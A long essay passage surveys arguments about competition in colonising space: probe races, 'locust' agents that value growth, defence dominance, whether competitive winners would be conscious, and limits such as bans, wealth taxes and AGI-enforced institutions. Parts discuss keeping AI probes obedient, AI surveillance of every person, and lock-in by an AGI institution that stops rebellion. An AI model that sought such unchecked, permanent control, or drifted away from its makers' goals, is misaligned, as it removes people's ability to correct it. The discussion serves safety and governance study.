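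Sandberg's work gives Dai's reply some support. Sandberg found that when two groups start from the same place at the same time and know each other's plans, the richer group wins everything, because it can send the same probes to the same targets slightly faster. But when both sides have reached the speed limit, the winner depends on luck, and it can become rational to send very large numbers of probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets.

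Dai's formula exactly describes such a lottery if the probes' delays are independent and have the same probability distribution. If A sends 300 probes to a galaxy and B sends 100, each of the 400 is equally likely to arrive first, so A has a 75% chance of winning. If both sides double their fleets, the odds stay the same and the extra probes are wasted. Greenblatt points out that probes take few resources to build, but this doesn't solve the problem, because each side still has a reason to send more than the other.

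The waste may still be small if everyone launches from home, because each side can then burn only what it started with. In the table above, two sides that start with one galaxy in total lose only 1% when they compete for 100 galaxies. If they start with one solar system and compete for the whole reachable universe, the loss is negligible. The loss becomes large if they can also burn the galaxies they capture to send more ships further out.

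The most important uncertainty is therefore how far probes can fly in a single journey. Another participant in the discussion argued against Dai that if probes can fly directly to the most distant galaxies, they pass the nearer ones long before anyone there can build a fleet to help. Dai replied that direct flights might be impossible or uncompetitive beyond perhaps ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies. If civilisations could also convert stars into energy quickly, galaxies in the middle would always have new targets within range.

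To estimate how much would be at risk, suppose colonists spread outwards in a sphere, and each journey covers a tenth of the final radius. If they burned every layer to reach the next, only the outermost layer would remain, which contains 27% of the volume. With journeys a hundredth of the radius, 3% would remain. If they flew directly from their starting point to each destination, they would burn only the starting point.

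Short journeys also increase the locust's advantage. Each layer is then only slightly larger than the one before, which is close to Dai's case of one galaxy competing for one more. Suppose that race repeats three times. The locust burns everything it holds each time, while the good side chooses whatever leaves it with the most after each race. The good side wins 29% of the first new galaxy, 16% of the second and 8% of the third, and ends with 0.62 of a galaxy. If it had burned everything to keep up in the first two races, it would have ended with 0.59.

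*Relativistic Colonization*, an essay responding to Armstrong and Sandberg, proposes a method of settlement that it describes as more efficient than sending a probe directly to every galaxy, and closer in many respects to Hanson's. Sandberg also found that stopping for fuel can be worthwhile on very long trips. Probes that start at half the speed of light can travel 86% further if they stop to accelerate again every billion years, but the fastest probes gain much less. Only one probe needs to continue from each stop, or enough to allow for losses, so these stops don't require burning a galaxy.

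Dai had suggested in 1998 that the waste could also be limited because the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that somebody would need to model it to find out.

### How locusts could arise

Hardly anyone would set out to build space probes that do nothing except spread, and Shulman thought it would be difficult to rally people behind the huge effort of launching them. He expected more support for probes that would later send back information, defend their makers or create something valuable.

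Carlsmith is more worried about a gradual shift. An agent that begins to value money or power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that wants them only as a means to something else. Competition could then favour agents that are partly like locusts long before any agent is completely like one.

Selection needs many generations to make a rare taste for growth common. Suppose one colony in a million values growth and so has 1% more successors per generation than the others. Such colonies would need about 1,400 generations to become as common as the rest. If each generation travels 100 light years, a billion light years allows for ten million generations, which is more than enough, but if probes fly directly to their destination, there is only one generation.

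Colonies could also prevent the change. Living things copy their genes with errors, but machines can compare several copies of their instructions and correct any differences. Shulman argued that this would make significant mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. Error correction would protect an instruction to stop and build something good, but also a locust's instructions, equally well. It wouldn't stop a colony from changing its mind for reasons other than copying errors.

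### Holding what one has reached

Winning a galaxy is of little use if somebody else can then take it. In a defence-dominant conflict, holding a resource requires much less spending than taking it. If an attacker has to spend 100 times as much as the defender, the defender can make an attack unprofitable by spending 1% of what the resource is worth. If the attacker has to spend only twice as much, the defender has to spend half of what it is worth. If the attacker only has to match the defender's spending, the defender has to spend the resource's full value to protect it, so nobody gains by holding it.

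In a comment under Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt put the chance that space is defence-dominant in most respects at perhaps 80%. He concluded that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Good agents would lose almost nothing if space is defence-dominant and almost everything if it isn't, so he thinks serious precautions are necessary until we know which is true.

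The main reason for optimism is that an attacker has to send its forces across enormous distances, while the defender can use the resources it already holds. But the most efficient large structures in space may be easy to hit because they can't dodge quickly. Defenders might then have to use smaller or tougher structures that produce less. Attackers might also find ways to make a star explode or collapse without using many resources.

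Carlsmith finds it remarkable that people are so confident about space warfare. If defence took a lot of resources, good agents would need large arsenals, and they couldn't negotiate arms limits with locusts that enjoyed building weapons.

Sandberg's finding that a race wastes little also depends on his assumption that nobody can take territory somebody else has claimed. His main reason for assuming this was that a defender could destroy its own resources rather than let an invader have them, leaving the invader with a loss. He noted that this threat deters only invaders that want the resources. A rival that valued the destruction itself might welcome it.

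Such a rival might also attack at a loss. Suppose two neighbours own 100 star systems each. The good side spends 5% of each system on defence, and attackers have to spend 100 times as much, so an attacker uses up five systems to capture one. A normal rival would never attack, but a locust that doesn't mind the loss could capture about 25 systems before it ran out, because each capture leaves it with four fewer. Good agents would therefore have to spend more on defence against a locust than against a paperclip-maximiser, though they would still keep most of what they had.

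The 80% estimate leaves out attacks that only destroy. Greenblatt excluded vacuum decay, an expanding bubble that would destroy everything it reached, because it gives nobody any resources. Based on what the best-informed people had told him, he put the chance that agents in our universe could do something like this at about 40%. If it is possible, a rival that wanted everything destroyed could defeat good agents even if they had won every battle over territory.

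### When a whole galaxy is worth more than two halves

Even a secure share may be less useful than it looks. Dai suggests that black holes could make value grow with the square of mass. If so, a side that burned a fifth of its mass in a race would lose 36% of the value it could have created.

The location of each side's territory would also matter. Suppose good agents and a rival split each of two equal clusters of galaxies evenly. Sandberg expects the expansion of the universe to cut separate clusters off from each other in about 100 billion years, so neither side can count on combining its two halves. Each half is worth a quarter of a whole cluster, so each side has the value of half a cluster. If they swapped halves so that each owned one whole cluster, each side's value would double.

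Even locusts might accept such a swap, since they would have as much to burn as before. But until the swap took place, each side would have a stronger reason to attack than if value grew in proportion to mass. A side that held half of a cluster and took the other half would quadruple the value of its holdings there, instead of doubling it.

### Launching before thinking

Good agents could lose the race to settle space if they spend too long deciding what they want. Greenblatt warned that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect, and could make it harder to put safeguards against locusts or vacuum decay in place everywhere. He thought that without serious precautions, such a race could destroy about as much value as locusts could.

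How much a delay costs depends on whether the later probes can fly faster. Sandberg's rule is that waiting is worthwhile if

L × (1/v<sub>1</sub> − 1/v<sub>2</sub>) > d

Here *L* is the distance, *v*<sub>1</sub> is the speed of a probe launched now, *v*<sub>2</sub> is the speed of one launched later and *d* is the delay. Suppose a rival launches at 99% of the speed of light and good agents think for 1,000 years before they follow. To overtake it on a journey of a billion light years, they need to travel at about 99.0001% of the speed of light, which takes about 0.006% more energy. They would still lose everything nearby, because even at the speed of light they couldn't overtake the rival within the first 99,000 light years, roughly the width of our galaxy.

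If the rival's probes already fly at the highest possible speed, good agents can never catch up, however long the journey. Apart from luck and accidents, a head start of one year would then be as decisive as one of 1,000 years. The rival therefore has a strong reason to launch as soon as its probes can reach that speed. Launching before then can be a mistake, because faster probes may overtake the first ones.

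Gathering resources first can also beat a head start. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches immediately for a target 200 light years away and takes 240 years to arrive. A second group with the other 20% would need 361 years if it launched directly, but it can arrive in 214 years if it settles nearby stars first and uses their resources for a faster launch. The first group could have prevented this by doing the same, so the example shows that launching immediately isn't always best.

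Good agents may be able to launch probes before they finish deliberating. Shulman suggested that probes could carry an instruction to obey later orders instead of a finished description of what to build. The probes could then claim territory while people at home went on discussing how to use it. This is the simplest form of flexible influence, and it would remove most of the disadvantage of taking time to reflect.

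It wouldn't remove all of it. The probes would have to remain obedient for billions of years, and any mistake in their design would spread to every place they settled. Nobody could recall them, because a message would have to catch up with probes moving at nearly the speed of light. For some distant galaxies, an order sent too late would never arrive, because the expansion of the universe would have carried them out of reach. Good agents would therefore need to know, before the first launch, how to build a machine that would stay obedient that long.

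## What a world shaped by unlimited competition would contain

If good agents lose most of space to rivals that value growth for its own sake, the damage depends on what those rivals fill it with. A universe of unconscious machines might be worth nothing, but if the machines had rich inner lives, it would still contain some of what good agents care about.

### Two ways evolution could go wrong

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the bleak view in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He described two futures in which evolution keeps producing more capable beings, but their lives lose whatever made them worth living. Both futures contradict the common assumption that evolution, having led from bacteria to us, leads to better forms of life.

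In one scenario, people have copied their minds into computers and can use specialised programs for mental tasks. A mind that hands its arithmetic to a program works faster and doesn't miss doing it. Later it hands over language, memory and planning. Minds that outsource more of their thinking prosper and copy themselves more often. If conscious thought is never the most efficient way to do a task, the most successful "people" will eventually be bundles of programs that experience nothing.

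In the other scenario, the winners stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, dancing, friendship and sport were probably useful to our ancestors, or at least came with traits that were, but they may not be useful in a different economy. An agent that still makes time for them will leave fewer copies than one that works constantly.

Some biologists think art and humour evolved as displays that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail. If so, they might survive wherever agents need to prove their abilities to strangers. Bostrom didn't think we could rely on this, because minds that can let others inspect them can prove their abilities with less effort.

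### When usefulness and value come apart

The bleak view depends on the premise that strong selection for what is useful removes what is valuable. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast conversation from November 2025, Carlsmith compares this to a company that cuts holidays to the amount that keeps its staff most productive, then abolishes them once it can build digital minds that need no rest. He adds that when someone selects hard for one trait, a related trait usually falls behind, because the most extreme cases of one are rarely the most extreme cases of the other.

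This statistical point is weaker than it sounds. Suppose power and goodness each follow a bell curve across 1,000 designs for a mind, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The most powerful design will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in power and, on average, 1.6 above average in goodness. Choosing for goodness directly would typically achieve 3.2, so choosing for power gives up half the possible improvement in goodness, but the expected result is still better than average.

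Selection removes goodness entirely only if the valuable trait uses resources and a substitute can do the same job with fewer. An imperfect correlation between goodness and competitive success is not enough. When both conditions hold, even a tiny difference in resources is enough, given time. If conscious minds multiply 0.1% more slowly per generation than unconscious ones, their share of the population falls from 99% to 1% in about 9,200 generations.

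The process might stop before then. Carlsmith's interviewer suggested that a rival that had seized every star could relax and reflect on what is good. Carlsmith agreed that if competition really ended, only the damage up to that point would matter. But the victor would still have to govern a huge civilisation, and its parts could keep competing, much as cancer cells compete inside a body.

### What the winners would have to be like

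Intelligence is the trait most likely to survive. Actual locusts are poor competitors in the long run, and a cancer dies with its host. But a rival that wants to take over galaxies has to build excellent spaceships and keep solving new problems, so Carlsmith expects it to go on learning.

A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that a superintelligence might find it most efficient to release a mindless blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith agreed that this could happen, but thought a blight would struggle against clever opponents. Intelligence alone is still limited comfort, because a universe full of intricate machines may be no better than one full of paperclips if nobody is there to experience it.

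Whether the winners would be conscious is much less certain. On Forethought's podcast, Carlsmith imagines that you open your head and find a computer made of gold. Someone then builds a silver computer that runs the same algorithm. It behaves as you do, and when it asks itself whether it is conscious, it goes through the same steps, none of which involves checking for gold, and answers yes. He concludes that if the gold brain is conscious, the silver one is too.

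He is less sure that this settles the question for real brains, which may not be computers in the same sense. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he thinks people who believe in digital consciousness dismiss this comparison too quickly. He thinks the arguments that only living tissue can be conscious are even weaker.

The gold and silver brains also run the same algorithm, but competition would change that algorithm. Bostrom's outsourcers replace their own ways of thinking with more efficient ones, so the argument doesn't show that they would stay conscious. They would stay conscious only if consciousness came with some ability that the winners need. Carlsmith suggests that it might come with being an intelligent agent that models itself and the world and can examine its own thoughts, but he treats this as an open question.

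Even if he is right, the amount of consciousness would depend on how the winners organised their work. For example, one self-aware planner might direct a billion machines that had no model of themselves.

Conscious agents can also be miserable. Carlsmith considers the possibility that pleasure consists partly in getting what one wants, which would give successful agents some of it, but he finds this less convincing. A contented agent may have little reason to keep striving, so competition could favour minds that are never satisfied. He compares such a future to nature today, which some people think is good on balance and others don't. He also doubts that useful things will be beautiful, since he finds gazelles beautiful but sees little beauty in missiles.

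Cooperation would probably survive among agents of similar strength, because each has something to offer and can fight back. But it would give weak agents little protection. Suppose a strong agent can either gain 1 unit of resources by trading with a weak neighbour or spend 1 unit to seize property worth 5. Unless somebody punishes theft, the strong agent ends up 3 units better off by stealing than by trading.

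Our treatment of farm animals suggests that recognising suffering isn't enough to prevent this. On the podcast, Carlsmith says that most meat-eaters would readily agree that a pig in a slaughterhouse feels pain. His interviewer points out that chickens can't make contracts with us, so we decide for them.

Competition might at least produce variety. Carlsmith notes that there is no single ranking of competitors, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Biologists have seen variety survive when each competitor beats one rival and loses to another. In a 2002 experiment, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. The first produced a poison that killed the second but not the third. The third outgrew the first because it didn't use energy to make poison, and the second outgrew the third because resistance also slows growth. All three strains survived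 when the bacteria competed only with their neighbours on a plate, but only the resistant strain survived in well-mixed flasks.

Distances in space would keep competitors apart, as the plate did in the experiment and the flask did not, so many kinds of winner might coexist. But the variety preserved in the experiment was in ways of competing. A world of a thousand kinds of unconscious factory would have that variety and still not be good.

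### Three thinkers who value the process

Some writers see more in the process itself. In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, tried to reconcile evolution with Christianity. He held that a complete account of the universe must include "the interior as well as the exterior of things" (quoted in Sherman, *An Ever Diverse Pair*). In his view, all matter has a trace of an inner side, and consciousness deepens as matter becomes more complex. He expected human minds to eventually unite through love, without losing their individuality, in what he called the Omega Point.

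If Teilhard was right, the most complex minds will also be the most conscious, and Bostrom's empty civilisation is impossible. He also expected life to stay varied. In a passage reproduced in Athenaeum Review, he describes each living thing as a source of diversification as well as multiplication. But he did not support unlimited competition, because he thought humanity would reach its goal together and not through the victory of a few.

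His critics doubted he had given any reason to believe this. The biologist Peter Medawar, in his review of *The Phenomenon of Man*, singled out Teilhard's claim that the best guarantee of a thing's happening is that it seems vitally necessary to us. This is a statement of faith and offers no mechanism that would keep minds conscious if unconscious ones needed fewer resources. Jones, in *The Phenomenon of Teilhard de Chardin*, sets one admirer's comparison of Teilhard with Marx and Darwin beside Medawar's verdict that most of *The Phenomenon of Man* is nonsense.

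The British philosopher Nick Land also thinks history has a direction, but he doesn't expect it to be good for humans. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's idea of capital, traces how he came to see capital as an artificial intelligence alien to humanity. Triple Ampersand (2025) quotes him calling the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space".

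Land rejects the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. As Pollack explains the dispute in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, any intelligent agent has reason to seek certain things, such as resources. Defenders of the thesis say that someone who wants these things for their own sake has mistaken a means for an end. Land doesn't accept that they serve a higher end, and asks where such an end would come from.

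Land values the "Will-to-Think", a mind's drive to reflect on and improve itself, including its values. *Book Review*, a 2024 discussion of Land's *Xenosystems* by a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises his argument that a mind that refuses to improve itself in this way chooses stupidity and will probably lose to one that does. The reviewer thinks this defeats looser versions of the orthogonality thesis, which assume that intelligence should serve the values humans already have.

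However, a paperclip-maximiser also has reason to think as well as it can, since better thinking gets it more paperclips. It only has to avoid talking itself out of wanting them. Land would need to show that this one restriction makes the maximiser much less capable. Even then, he would have shown which minds win, but not whether their victory was good.

Robin Hanson's model of space settlement describes a wasteful race, but he is more optimistic about what our successors will be like. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that AI systems are our descendants and that fighting them because they seem strange is an evolutionary mistake. By "genes" he means anything that shapes the behaviour of later generations, including culture. People are now giving AI systems tendencies towards laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty, and he expects these systems to pass those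 tendencies on when they help build their successors.

Hanson compares AI to the settlement of space. Someone might want to keep everyone on Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those at home and might harm them. Hanson thinks this makes no sense before any such people exist, since they would be as much our descendants as the people who stayed. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of this case in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, people fear AI systems more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to kill everyone or to want a worthless future. If neither is true, the extra fear is just partiality towards one's own group.

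Hanson's comparison is a useful check on the assumption that human descendants would keep our values, but his list of inherited traits is less reassuring under strong competition. In a conversation that Lantz reports in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson predicts most confidently that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. If so, they will keep laughter and liberty only where these remain useful or are at most a slight disadvantage. Another participant worried about AI systems that want only profit. Hanson's reply that people want profit already leaves out that they also want to spend it on other things.

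### Why winning doesn't make something good

Carlsmith doesn't think power is good in itself. On Forethought's podcast, he uses a story about three fish to explain why we shouldn't trust competition just because it produced us. A small fish creates a middle-sized fish, which eats it. The middle-sized fish is glad this happened, but it would be a fool to create a big fish on the same principle.

Carlsmith's interviewer suggested that if there are objective moral truths, minds clever enough to win would discover them. Carlsmith doubts this would be enough. Being right about mathematics makes agents more powerful, so competition favours it. But if being wrong about one branch of mathematics were an advantage, enough selection would produce minds that got that branch wrong. In the same way, competition could favour minds that ignored moral truths, or knew them and didn't care.

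He still doesn't dismiss the winners. If they had godlike understanding, he would want to know whether they were conscious and what moral status they had. He has also come to dislike his own word "locust", because it makes such agents sound like pests. At his talk, someone asked whether the winners might develop good things that humans have never imagined. He thought this was possible, but saw no particular reason to expect competition to produce such things by accident.

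### The market objection

Another questioner at Carlsmith's talk pointed out that competition often rewards goodness. Companies succeed by giving people what they want, and AI systems that nobody wants to buy will fail. Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy the preferences of those who can pay. If one unconscious machine wants staples and another wants paperclips, they can trade efficiently, and both will get more of what they want. Someone who thinks every satisfied preference is good should welcome this trade, but someone who cares about conscious beings may see no value in it.

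The objection is strongest while people own most of the wealth. Suppose the economy grows 1,000-fold and people's share of it falls from 100% to 0.1%. They can still buy as many manufactured goods as before, and more if prices fall. But the supply of land on Earth doesn't grow with the economy. If all owners of wealth spend the same fraction of it on land, people can afford only 0.1% of the land. They might live comfortably for a while and still have almost no influence over the long-run future.

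On the podcast, Carlsmith adds that even this outcome depends on rules that limit violence. Without those rules, a powerful competitor doesn't need to please its customers and can take what they own.

### How much would be lost

A simple calculation shows how much these uncertainties matter. Let a future run by good agents be worth 1. If *q* is the chance that they lose and *v* is the expected value of the winners' world, the expected loss is

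q × (1 − v)

In the next table, the winners' world is worth either half as much as a good one or nothing. The last column uses a 20% chance of losing, in line with Greenblatt's rough estimate of the risk from letting locusts compete freely.

| Chance that the winners' world is worth half a good one | Expected loss if good agents lose | Expected loss if they have a 20% chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
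| 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 15% |
| 100% | 50% | 10% |

Even if the winners' world were certain to be half as good as a good future, that would only halve the loss. The table also leaves out the possibility that their world is worse than nothing. A 25% chance that it is as bad as a good future is good would cancel out a 50% chance that it is half as good as one.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a good future is worth 1 and that there is a 60% chance the winners are conscious. If they are, there is a 50% chance that their world is worth 0.5, a 20% chance that it is worth −1 because of the suffering in it, and a 30% chance that it is worth nothing. Its expected value is 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.2), or 0.03, so if they won, we would lose 97% of the value of a good future. Proof that they would be conscious would only lower this loss to 95%. Evidence that their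 lives would be happy could make a much bigger difference. If conscious winners were certain to create a world worth 0.5, the loss would fall to 70%, even with the chance that they are conscious still at 60%.

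## Limiting the competition, and what that risks

If one of 100 fishing boats starts using dynamite, the other 99 can keep their share of the catch by using dynamite too, or they can ban it. Similarly, Christiano argues at the end of his post on the strategy-stealing assumption that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority's harmful strategy, because the majority can stop the minority from using it.

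Stopping a rival doesn't require being good at its methods or willing to use them, so even agents who refuse to lie or kill for advantage have this option. But they have to notice the rival in time, agree to act, and still be stronger when they do. In the earlier example of a rival that starts with 1% of resources and grows slightly faster than everyone else, the majority still holds 90% after about 250 years. If the majority waits until the shares are equal, stopping the rival would mean fighting a war against an opponent as strong as itself.

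### Which limit suits which disadvantage

Carlsmith describes two ways to deal with values that would win an open competition: keep them from arising, or keep them from growing strong enough to matter. His examples are a ban on creating agents with locust-like values, and enforced limits on settling space, reproduction, technological progress and military power. Such limits differ in who has to agree to them and in how long they remain possible:

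| Rival's advantage | Possible limit | Who has to agree | What inspectors watch | If the rival has already grown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It saves more | Tax on wealth | Every country where it could keep its money | Who owns what | Works until the rival can refuse to pay |
| It values growth for its own sake | Ban on creating such agents | Everyone able to build one | The goals of new AI systems | Too late, and only force remains |
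| It launches space probes first | No launches before an agreed date | Everyone able to launch | Launch sites and spacecraft | Too late for probes already near top speed |
| It copies itself faster | Cap on copies, or on what each copy receives | Everyone who runs large computers | Chips and electricity | Works until the copies outweigh everyone else |
| It arms faster | Cap on weapons | Every armed party | Factories and stockpiles | Works only if the others are still much stronger |
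| It manipulates people | Protected places to think | Mainly the people concerned | Who talks to them | Protects only those whose minds it hasn't changed |

Christiano suggested a wealth tax. Suppose a rival makes up 1% of the population and starts with 1% of all wealth. Each year it keeps 98% of what it has, everyone else keeps 97%, and all earn the same return. Without a tax, the rival ends up with nearly everything. If the government takes 1% of all wealth each year and divides the money equally among the population, the rival's share levels off at about 11%. With a 2% tax, it levels off at about 2%. The tax also falls on good agents who save, including any patient fund they have set up to match the rival, so it partly undoes that remedy.

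The narrowest limit would be to ban locust-like agents and allow every other set of values, as a member of Carlsmith's audience proposed. Carlsmith replied that this would help if very few value systems were dangerous, but that somebody would first have to examine all the other ways good values might be at a disadvantage.

Inspectors would also find it hard to tell whom to ban. Shulman's Eudaimonians race across the universe as his Locusts do until they reach the last galaxies, so for billions of years inspectors could not tell them apart by their behavior. They would have to examine the agents' goals, and nobody can yet do this reliably. Another questioner pointed out that the first locust-like agents will probably be only partly locust-like. A company whose managers have come to enjoy growth a little for its own sake is a mild case, and a ban broad enough to cover it might cover most large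 companies.

Delaying the settlement of space seems to sacrifice little by comparison. Christiano guesses that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future's value, so a 1,000-year ban would lose about a millionth. If the ban lowered the chance of losing everything by a thousandth of a percentage point, the expected gain would be ten times that loss. A paperclip-maximiser should accept the same reasoning. But everyone who can launch has to comply, because even a one-year head start can be decisive once probes fly at the highest possible speed.

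Limits on reproduction are far more intrusive for families than for AI systems, whose copies need chips and electricity that inspectors can measure. Some weapons inspections may be necessary anyway, since Carlsmith notes that technologies capable of destroying everything might call for similar control even if no value system had a competitive advantage. If so, only the inspections beyond those are a drawback of protecting good values.

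### Letting machines compete while people think

In 2021 Christiano proposed the less drastic approach of separating competition from deliberation. He uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars. It pushes people to adopt whatever ideas spread best and to rely on whichever AI is available first. He fears competition will speed up over the next century and lead people to values they would not have chosen.

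Two people, Alice and Bob, could avoid this by agreeing to stop competing until they know what they want. Christiano thinks this would be difficult, because they would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. He proposes that each instead leave the competing to an aligned AI, much like the assistants in Carlsmith's sketch. Alice and Bob think and talk at their own pace, and later tell their AIs how to use the resources the AIs have gathered.

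Limiting the competition would remove most of the disadvantage of thinking slowly, which exists because the AI systems keep acting before their owners finish thinking. It would also reduce the harm competing does to the competitors, since decades of fighting change people who plan to fight first and reflect later.

The other disadvantages would remain. Alice would still lose ground by refusing to lie and by spending money on her children, and Bob's AI could still threaten people she loves. The proposal also depends on alignment, because if Alice can't align her AI, her best way to compete is to build a system that will eventually compete with her.

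One commenter doubted that the separation would hold. As competition becomes stranger, Alice's AI may face choices she has no clear wishes about. It would then have to ask her, and she would have to deliberate about the competition that the AI was supposed to keep away from her.

Persuasion is a harder problem, and Christiano doesn't think it has a clean solution. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but each can use the conversation to manipulate the other. They could deliberate separately for a long time, but either might turn hostile in the meantime, and the other would have trouble telling. They could agree to ban certain kinds of manipulation, but people who benefit from advertising or shouting matches would have reason to use those methods to oppose the ban before it took effect.

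The contest can also prevent Alice and Bob from reaching a compromise. While neither knows who will win, both may be glad to promise the loser a tenth of everything. If they are still discussing the details when Alice's AI wins, she no longer needs the deal. Christiano suggests that they agree early not to look at the result until they have settled on terms.

His most serious reservation is that limiting competition removes a check on bad reasoning. A community that reasons badly could keep its resources forever and devote them to a project that nobody would want after thinking clearly. Wei Dai goes further, suspecting that good habits of reasoning spread largely because societies with those habits conquered others or forced them to keep up, and that nobody knows how to maintain the habits without such pressure. He put the loss from bad deliberation at well over half of the future's potential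 value.

Christiano's guess was about 20%. Half of that would come from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and he thought competition might prevent half of those. On his figures, giving up the discipline of competition would lose about 5% of the future. This is less than the 20% that Greenblatt expects to lose by letting locusts compete freely, but both numbers are guesses. Dai's view would also make competition more valuable.

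Christiano hopes to keep some of the discipline by allowing safer contests. States could compete to be good places to live, for example, instead of fighting wars. He is also inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI will make possible, so that people can't permanently tie their resources to a view they would later reject.

### The case against limits

Carlsmith compares the control such limits require to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The authorities would have to act against agents that had not yet harmed anyone, based on a forecast of who would grow too strong. Any body powerful enough to do this everywhere could use the same power against its critics.

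A tyranny of this kind might also be much harder to end than earlier ones. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, reviews what has brought governments down. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Other governments fell when leaders died and their successors wanted something different, or when soldiers joined a coup. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and one that ran on loyal AI systems would not depend on soldiers or officials who might change sides.

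People who argue for control usually imagine the version they would like, and they may get another. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let a good future be worth 1 and an unlimited competition 0.8, following Greenblatt's estimate. Suppose limits would prevent the whole loss if they worked as intended, but might produce a tyranny instead:

| Value of the tyranny | Highest chance of tyranny at which limits are still worthwhile |
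|---|---|
| Half as good as a good future | 40% |
| Worth nothing | 20% |
| As bad as a good future is good | 10% |

These thresholds depend heavily on Greenblatt's view that space probably favours defenders. If we knew that attackers had the advantage and that unlimited competition would lose nearly everything, limits would be worth imposing even with a 90% chance that they led to a worthless tyranny. If we knew that defenders had the advantage, stopping locusts would justify almost no risk of tyranny. So it would be very valuable to find out which side has the advantage before anyone imposes permanent limits.

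Limiting competition could also go badly without anyone being cruel. Carlsmith mentions incompetence, uniformity and the vices of guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out while their own work gets worse. A civilisation might stop exploring and learning, and if its founders had been wrong about what was good, nobody would be able to show them.

Competition also continues inside the body that limits it. Suppose an inspectorate gives more staff to offices that report more threats. Officials who care about the size of their office will report more threats, so their offices will grow and train most of the next generation of inspectors. After a few decades, an organisation that began with no interest in power may be full of people who value it. Carlsmith points out that this kind of selection happens at every level, and he asks whether a controlling body would have to stop all of it, or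 what that would even mean.

Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require restricting competition a good deal, at least against locust-like values. An audience member said this sounds like the targeted limits liberal democracies already put on capitalism. Carlsmith largely agreed, saying that "sometimes the true take is kind of boring". The comparison supports rules that forbid particular acts and leave everything else open. But democracies usually find out that a rule is bad by living with it or by watching neighbours that do things differently, and there would be no such neighbours under a worldwide rule.

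### Whether limits can last

Even good limits are of little use if they lapse before the danger has passed. A limit with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000, which is far longer than any human institution has been reliable.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, they think the institution could pursue almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

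The institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. It could keep several copies and correct errors by majority vote, as space colonies could. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five only 0.001%. Keeping the copies in different places would protect the goals from anything short of a global catastrophe. An institution that stored entire minds could also ask them how a rule applied to cases the institution's founders never imagined.

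Keeping the same goals while learning about the world is harder, because new experiences might change what an AI wants. For important decisions, the institution could wake several copies of an AI in its original state and explain the situation to each in a different order. The institution could act on their answer if they agreed, or choose something safe that avoids the question if they kept disagreeing. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or new technology. Stability is therefore easiest for a society that stops learning, which is the stagnation Carlsmith fears.

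Lastly, the institution would have to prevent rebellion. *AGI and Lock-in* considers having an AI watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times what the world produced. But the paper reports that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $19 trillion a year after 20 years. Chips are approaching physical limits, so the trend may not continue, though AGI could make the world much richer.

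Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the institution could probably survive by controlling only powerful weapons and unauthorised space travel, and perhaps the spread of a few ideas. Once it had claimed all the space it could reach, it might not need to control travel. This suggests that some other limits could be temporary too. A ban on creating locusts matters most before every galaxy is claimed, because after that a new locust can do little harm if defenders have a large advantage.

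A limit also doesn't have to be fully reliable at the start. If it has a 1% chance of failing each year at first, and its guardians halve that risk every 50 years, it has about a 37% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stayed at 1%, the limit would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years.

These arguments are about what is feasible, and they assume that somebody solves alignment. The authors are confident that information could be preserved and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the same values while learning. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens.

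The philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of Forethought's series *Better Futures*, answers the objection that the effects of anything we do now will disappear over long periods. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, he lists developments that could make early choices last, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, and the first immortal beings. He isn't very confident that these will occur, but considers them likely enough to make work on them valuable.

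Several of these developments would preserve a bad limit just as well as a good one. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions a possible safeguard, an institution that resists every kind of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as a democratic vote. This would let people repeal a bad limit, but it would also give anyone who wanted to escape the limit a reason to manipulate voters. A rival might need to win only one vote if it could then launch probes that nobody could recall.

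Proposals for actual institutions are still at an early stage. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes its suggestions briefly and only as potential actions. In January 2026, Forethought published further essays on world government and on a global convention to govern rapid growth in machine intelligence.

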